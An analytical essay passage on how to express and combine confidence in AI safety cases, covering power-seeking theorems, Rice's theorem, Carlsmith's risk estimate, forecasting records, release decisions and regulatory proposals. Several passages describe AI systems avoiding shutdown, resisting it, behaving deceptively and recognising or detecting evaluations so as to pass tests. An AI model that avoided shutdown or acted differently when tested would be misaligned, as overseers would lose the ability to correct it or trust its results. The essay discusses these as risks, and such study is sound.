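In *Degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities* (2024), the philosopher Jeremy Goodman argues that confidence, in the ordinary English sense, does not behave like a probability. Suppose Juan thinks it 90% likely that he weighs at least 75 kilograms, and 90% likely that he weighs at most 77. It is then 80% likely that he weighs between 75 and 77. If being confident of something just meant thinking it more than, say, 85% likely, Juan would be confident of each limit but not of both together. Yet it sounds contradictory to say that he is confident he weighs at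 least 75 and confident he weighs at most 77, but not confident that he weighs between 75 and 77.

In another of Goodman's examples, a coach thinks that Petra will win a race. We can ask how likely the coach thinks it is that Quinn will win, but it is strange to ask how confident the coach is of this, because the coach doesn't think Quinn will win. Goodman concludes that people have a degree of confidence only in what they think is true. On this account, a person is confident of something to a given degree if it is true in every possibility left open at that degree. A matching probability is necessary but not sufficient. If two claims are each true in all those possibilities, then both are true together in all of them, which is why Juan's two confident beliefs seem to lead to a third.

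This theory is about the word "confident", and Goodman acknowledges that speakers differ on some of the examples and that people used to Bayesian talk may not share the intuitions. It gives no reason to stop using credences. But if it is right about most speakers, it explains how a safety case can mislead without containing a false sentence. A manager who reads "we are confident" beside each of 50 claims will naturally conclude that the engineers are confident that all 50 are true, when their credence in that may be 0.61. Giving numbers is clumsier, but it shows how much confidence falls when the claims are combined.

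### Ranges of credence

Even people who accept credences as the right measure may find 0.8 too exact. Some philosophers and statisticians therefore use imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's opinion by a range or set of probabilities. They compare a coin that has landed heads in half of thousands of tosses with a coin of unknown bias. A credence of 0.5 in heads seems to describe both, though the evidence is very different.

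A Bayesian can reply that a well-tested coin and an unknown one differ in how much new evidence changes the credence in heads. After ten heads in a row, it hardly moves for the well-tested coin but rises a lot for the unknown one. This is a good reply about coins, but the case for reporting a range of probabilities is stronger when the evidence doesn't favor any particular number over nearby ones, as with the prior probability that a new kind of AI system is safe. Reporting 0.8 would then imply more precise knowledge than the assessor has.

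To update a range of probabilities, an assessor updates every probability in it. If the assessor's prior that a system is safe ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, one pass on the original safety test changes the range to between 0.43 and 0.92. After eight independent passes, the range is 0.9994 to 0.99996, and the disagreement about the prior no longer matters.

Repeating a test cannot settle what its results mean if the assessor doesn't know how informative the test is. Suppose the prior probability that a system is safe is exactly 0.8, and the likelihood ratio for a pass is between 1.06 (if unsafe systems usually recognize the test) and 3 (if they don't). After one pass, the probability that the system is safe is between 0.81 and 0.92. After eight passes, it is between 0.86 and 0.99996, which is a wider range. Reporting a single probability would hide this uncertainty.

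Someone who starts with a range of priors covering every probability strictly between 0 and 1 will still have that whole range after any finite amount of ordinary evidence, because however strong that evidence is, some priors are extreme enough to outweigh it. The assessor therefore has to exclude some priors from the start, and justifying the ends of the remaining range can be as hard as justifying a single number. Conservative Bayesian inference is a workable compromise. It uses a set of priors, which the engineer chooses by making a definite claim that others can question.

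### Numbers in practice

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who write safety cases for a living and found them wary of these calculations. They preferred methods without numbers, and most commonly used review by colleagues, searches for defeaters and checklists. The obstacles they mentioned to assessing confidence included the extra work, subjective results and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted. The researchers recruited people they knew professionally, so the sample may not be typical.

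Some evidence supports doubts about methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposed methods and got every one to give implausible results by changing the examples its inventors had used.

Another approach counts how many defeaters, or identified doubts about the case, have been resolved. A case in which engineers have resolved 12 of 14 doubts scores "12 out of 14". The method's inventors call this score a Baconian probability, but it is not a probability in the usual sense and should not be read as a credence of 12/14. The score is easy to understand but easy to inflate, for instance by splitting a minor doubt into five and resolving them all. Experts disagree about whether resolving a doubt should raise confidence above where it stood before the doubt was identified or only restore it to that level. From a Bayesian point of view,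 failing to confirm a doubt is evidence for safety if the investigation would probably have confirmed a real problem.

Barrett and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They found it hard to produce credible numbers but thought the attempt improved the case, because it showed which doubts mattered most. That seems the best defense of assigning numbers. In the fragment about cyberattacks, one claim has a credence of 0.6, which caps the credence in the whole argument at 0.6, so work on the other claims achieves little until someone improves that one. The same claim would need work first if its credence were 0.5 or 0.7.

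Researchers also disagree about whether safety cases for the most capable AI systems deserve the name. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and AI researchers have appealed to such precedents. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that the AI versions have lost what made the originals useful. In established industries, work on a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. The AI versions mostly consist of an argument, made shortly before release, that testers have found nothing wrong. Most of the confidence in an aircraft engine's safety comes from decisions made during its design, so passing tests is not enough for anyone to consider it safe. Feakins and colleagues also criticize the cyberattack template that Barrett and colleagues used, because it offers evidence but no argument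 for one of its main claims, that the system poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

Lee and colleagues think developers cannot apply the older methods to AI unchanged. An engineer designs a brake to do a specified job, whereas developers often discover what a language model can do only after training it. There may also be no agreed right answer to test the model against. Developers then argue that a system is no worse than what people used before, but that is weak evidence of safety if nobody ever showed the earlier option was safe.

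Both criticisms seem right, and they are compatible. If developers cannot specify a model's abilities in advance, they have less design evidence than an engine maker, so the record of how they trained and monitored the model matters more. The results on failure-free testing support this, since high confidence in a very low failure rate always had to come partly from something other than tests.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). This partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases begin too late. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new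 level of capability brings new complexity. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes safeguards for each stage from training to release. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and protects against misuse and misalignment after release.

Standards for cars and aircraft software prescribe how much assurance work each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI, so developers have to decide for themselves how much confidence a safety case must justify.

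## Claims of danger, and deciding without certainty

How confident people should be that an AI system is safe before they release it depends partly on how dangerous it might be. Arguments that AI is dangerous take the same forms as arguments that it is safe. Some are theorems that depend on assumptions, and others multiply the probabilities of several steps. Neither kind justifies certainty, so people have to act without being sure that AI is dangerous or that it is safe.

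### Theorems about agents that seek power

In 2008 Steve Omohundro, who later joined Tegmark in calling for provably safe systems, argued that an advanced AI with almost any goal will tend to protect itself, gather resources and resist changes to its goal, unless its designers prevent this. He called these tendencies the basic AI drives. For example, a chess computer cannot win games while it is off, so avoiding shutdown serves its goal. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues made part of this argument precise. They proved that in many simple mathematical worlds, and for most reward functions (rules that give each outcome a value), the best strategy keeps options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown.

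A hypothetical robot can let its operators switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If a reward function gives each of the four outcomes a value at random, each is equally likely to have the highest value, so the best outcome requires staying on for three quarters of such reward functions. If the robot could choose among 99 outcomes by staying on, the figure would be 99%.

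The theorem is about agents that always follow the best strategy for their reward function, and its claim about "most" reward functions doesn't account for how developers choose them. Developers can train a robot to accept shutdown, and a trained neural network may not maximize anything. We therefore need a credence for how well the theorem applies to a real system, as we do for a proof of safety. Someone who has a credence of 0.2 that the robot meets the assumptions, and accepts the figure of three quarters if it does, should have a credence of at least 0.15 that it will avoid shutdown. The credence could be higher because the robot might also avoid shutdown for a reason outside the theorem, such as imitating people.

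Observation can settle more questions than the theorems can. Bengio and colleagues cite the theoretical arguments along with reports that AI systems have behaved deceptively and resisted shutdown when their objectives were incomplete. The theorems would not apply to their disinterested predictor if it has no goals, as they intend.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some pessimists argue that proving an AI system safe is impossible in principle, and cite a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. Rice proved that for any such property, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

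A simple case shows how the proof works. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever print a certain password. Someone could then take any program P and write a new one that runs P silently and prints the password when P finishes. The new program prints the password only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

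Rice's theorem applies only to procedures that must give the right answer for every program. A verifier can approve the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest, including some safe ones. Engineers can also write programs that are easy to verify, like the earlier one that replaces every output above 100 with 100. The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, and such proofs exist for seL4 and the Signal library.

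Rice's theorem is a good reason not to expect a tool that can judge every AI system, but it doesn't cast doubt on developers' ability to verify a system they designed to be verified. Developers may never manage to verify a large neural network trained without verification in mind, but the theorem does not rule out a proof.

### Carlsmith's estimate

The best-known attempt to put a number on the danger, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), multiplies his credences in six premises about the period up to 2070. Each credence assumes that the earlier premises are true.

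| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand how power over humans works, and beat the best humans at tasks such as research or persuasion | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Versions that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive to use | 0.40 | 0.21 |
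| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The result was about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% in May 2022. The original figures are now mainly of historical interest, since AI has advanced so much that 0.65 looks low for the first premise. Someone who took the first two premises as settled and kept the other four numbers would get about 10%.

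The multiplication does not require the premises to be independent, because each credence is conditional on the earlier premises being true. But small changes to several credences can change the product substantially. Raising each of the first five by 0.1 gives 12%, and lowering each by 0.1 gives about 2%. Carlsmith's own low and high figures gave results from about 1% to 40%, and he reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

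Carlsmith also warned that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so arguments with more steps tend to produce lower estimates. This bias makes AI seem less dangerous in his argument, but it makes a system with a long safety case seem less safe. Someone who distrusts one estimate for this reason should distrust the other too. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, which also gave about 5%, though he doubted that this removed the bias. Since a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, 5% was a lower bound on the risk he was describing.

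Researchers can test some parts of the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto narrower claims, one of which is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite evidence that systems detect when someone is evaluating them. Such evidence is more useful than another opinion about the final percentage.

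### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using these estimates in government at all. They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can combine physics with the record of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk of a large one, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics. That leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

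Estimates of the danger vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on other questions) put it at 0.38%, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

A forecaster's calibration cannot settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is equally good except that they never give a probability below 1%, and so might overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Showing reliably that the first is better would take on the order of a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or about a hundred million with a logarithmic score.

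Bayesians can accept all this and still point out that a decision implies some weighting of the risks. Suppose a rule would cost $5 billion and halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The rule is worth the cost if that chance is above 1%, since 0.01 × 0.5 × $1 trillion = $5 billion. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were below 1%. Carlsmith similarly says that actions often express "bets" about the future without explicit forecasts. If the tournament's two medians had been estimates of this risk, they would have supported opposite decisions.

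This reply shows that governments cannot avoid weighing the risks, but it does not show that they can justify a particular weighting to the public. Narayanan and Kapoor care most about that justification. They do not object to companies using forecasts, but they think a state should not restrict people's freedom based on a controversial guess. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, which is sensible where such policies exist. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is a judgment about the probability of an unprecedented event, so their own objections apply to it.

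### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts about AI's abilities are easier to check than forecasts of extinction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what people had expected. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were usually a little too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

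| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
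| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026, by Todd's count |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the first two questions were higher than most, but still far too low. He had also given only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027. But he and most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output yet.

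AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a different impression. Of its five settled predictions, one came true and the other four all set too early a date for change, including the prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site collects "the loudest public predictions about AI", a selection that overrepresents bold claims, so its result is compatible with Todd's.

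These results are weaker evidence about calibration than the size of the misses suggests. Two of Todd's five formal forecasts fell outside his stated ranges. If the ranges were meant to be right 80% of the time, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about 26% of the time, even if the misses were independent. They probably were not, because a single surprise, such as a faster overall trend, can make many forecasts wrong at once.

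The record is better evidence about Carlsmith's first premise than about the others, because a model that does well on a mathematics test may or may not seek power. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if people trusted either group in the tournament, it should be the superforecasters, who have since predicted AI progress less accurately than the experts. That is some reason to give the experts' higher estimates of risk more weight than Narayanan and Kapoor did.

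AI may soon make better forecasts than either group. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. No one yet knows how quickly their performance declines on more unusual questions, including very unusual ones such as the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

### Deciding whether to release a system

Nobody can be certain that an AI system is safe, as a critic may say, or that it is dangerous, as its developer may reply. Neither point is a reason to choose between releasing the system and holding it back, because every option has uncertain results. Releasing a medical AI might harm patients, and holding it back might leave other patients without a correct diagnosis. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero". The choice has to depend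 on how likely and how serious the harms are under each option.

Suppose that releasing a system brings a benefit of $20 million, and that a serious failure would cost $10 billion. Holding it back brings neither. If *p* is the credence that releasing it will lead to the failure, then:

expected value of release = $20 million − *p* × $10 billion

This is positive when *p* is below 0.2%.

| Credence of serious harm | Expected loss | Value of release | Better choice | Error that would reverse the choice |
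|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | −$80 million | Hold back | Credence more than 5 times too high |
| 0.1% | $10 million | $10 million | Release | Credence more than 2 times too low |
| 0.01% | $1 million | $19 million | Release | Credence more than 20 times too low |

In every row the assessor is at least 99% confident that no serious harm will occur, but in the first row that is not enough to justify release. A precise estimate matters only near the threshold. The assessor in the last row could be wrong by a factor of ten and still be right to release the system. The estimate in the middle row needs to be accurate to within a factor of two, which is hard to achieve for a new kind of AI.

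The low figure is also unreliable if the argument behind it might be flawed. If a safety case has a 1% chance of being worthless, and the risk of serious harm is 20% if it is, the credence in serious harm rises from 0.01% to about 0.21%, which is just enough to reverse the decision.

The mean is the right number for a single decision, even when a risk might be either very small or fairly large. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that "means are misleading" when estimates range over several orders of magnitude. He gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but would rather emphasize that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. That emphasis is useful for describing someone's uncertainty.

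For example, suppose the risk from releasing the system is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The mean risk is 0.505%, which weighs against release, although the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 0.1%, would favor it. If developers released 1,000 such systems, they would gain $20 billion in benefits and could expect about five disasters, costing $50 billion.

Studying the risk further may be better than releasing the system or abandoning it. If a $3 million study could reveal which risk is the true one, the developer could release the system only if the risk was 0.01%. The developer would then gain $19 million half the time, or $9.5 million on average, which leaves $6.5 million after paying for the study. Releasing the system without the study would lose $30.5 million on average. The distribution that Bates wants to emphasize matters here because it shows how much the developer could learn.

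This method fails if someone treats a loss as infinite. Any positive credence in an infinite loss outweighs every finite benefit, and Cromwell's rule forbids a credence of zero. Withholding the system does not avoid the problem, because there is also a tiny chance that humanity will die out without it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of an eternity in hell makes it rational to believe in God. A very large finite loss does not cause this problem, though the credence of harm must be lower for release to be worthwhile.

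### Who has to show what

The calculation includes everyone's gains and losses, but a company may consider only its own. If the developer receives the whole $20 million and can lose no more than the $1 billion it is worth, its threshold is 2% instead of 0.2%. It would profit on average from releasing a system with a 1% risk, although the public would lose. This is one reason to have outside rules, including rules about who must produce the evidence.

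The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. For example, outsiders might be able to narrow a system's risk only to between 0.05% and 1%. The system then stays off the market if the developer must show that the risk is below 0.2%, but the developer can release it if the government must show that the risk is above 0.2%.

Aviation regulators require manufacturers to show that their aircraft meet a numerical safety target. The usual target is at most one catastrophic failure of each type in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived it from the accident record of large aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million hours, with about a tenth of these caused by technical systems. That made one such accident per ten million hours, which regulators divided among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures. The figure of 100 was arbitrary, but anyone can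 see how the target was derived. AI developers have no comparable accident record to start from.

Under the proposals for AI in late 2026, developers would also have to provide evidence, but without numerical targets for risk. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the general pace of development. In June, Anthropic (2026) had proposed that developers test their models for certain catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced those risks, and answer to a government agency with the power to act.

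A draft bill by Anthropic that leaked in October would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Safety advocates said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). A threshold for how bad the harm must be is incomplete without one for how likely it must be, because almost any powerful system has some chance of causing $1 billion in damage.

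In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits that would change over time. AI companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a duty to show safeguards is better than none, but "sufficient" could mean leaving a 1% risk or a 0.01% risk, and those lead to opposite decisions in the example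 above.

### Objections to putting the burden on developers

Rules of this kind have drawbacks even when they work. If a system is safe, nobody benefits from it during the months its developer spends proving this. The rules may also burden small companies more than large ones, because a small company may not be able to afford a department that writes safety cases. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Exempting smaller developers would help, as long as their systems are less dangerous.

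Narayanan and Kapoor would put the burden on people who want restrictions, because restrictions limit freedom. This is a reasonable default for activities that mainly affect those who choose them, but it is less convincing when strangers would bear most of the harm, as in the example of the company that can lose only $1 billion. An alternative is to make developers pay for the harm they cause. Amodei wants to keep that liability in full, but a company cannot pay more than it has. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that liability is vital but not enough, and he calls Anthropic's standard of responsible behavior "woefully inadequate".

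Someone must also decide whether a developer has met its burden. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei wants to slow a race his own company is winning. This objection to self-regulation supports outside judges more than it supports having no rules. Competition between companies is another difficulty. OpenAI says that pausing training of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and argues that rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

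Finally, a standard can be so strict that it amounts to a ban. Nobody could test a chatbot for long enough to show a failure rate of one in a billion, and demanding certainty would rule out every system, including those already in use. A threshold based on the size of the possible loss need not have this effect. In the example, suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that an assumption of its safety argument is false, and has good evidence that only one such failure in ten would cause serious harm. The risk from this source would be about 0.1%, which is below the 0.2% threshold if other sources add less than another 0.1%.
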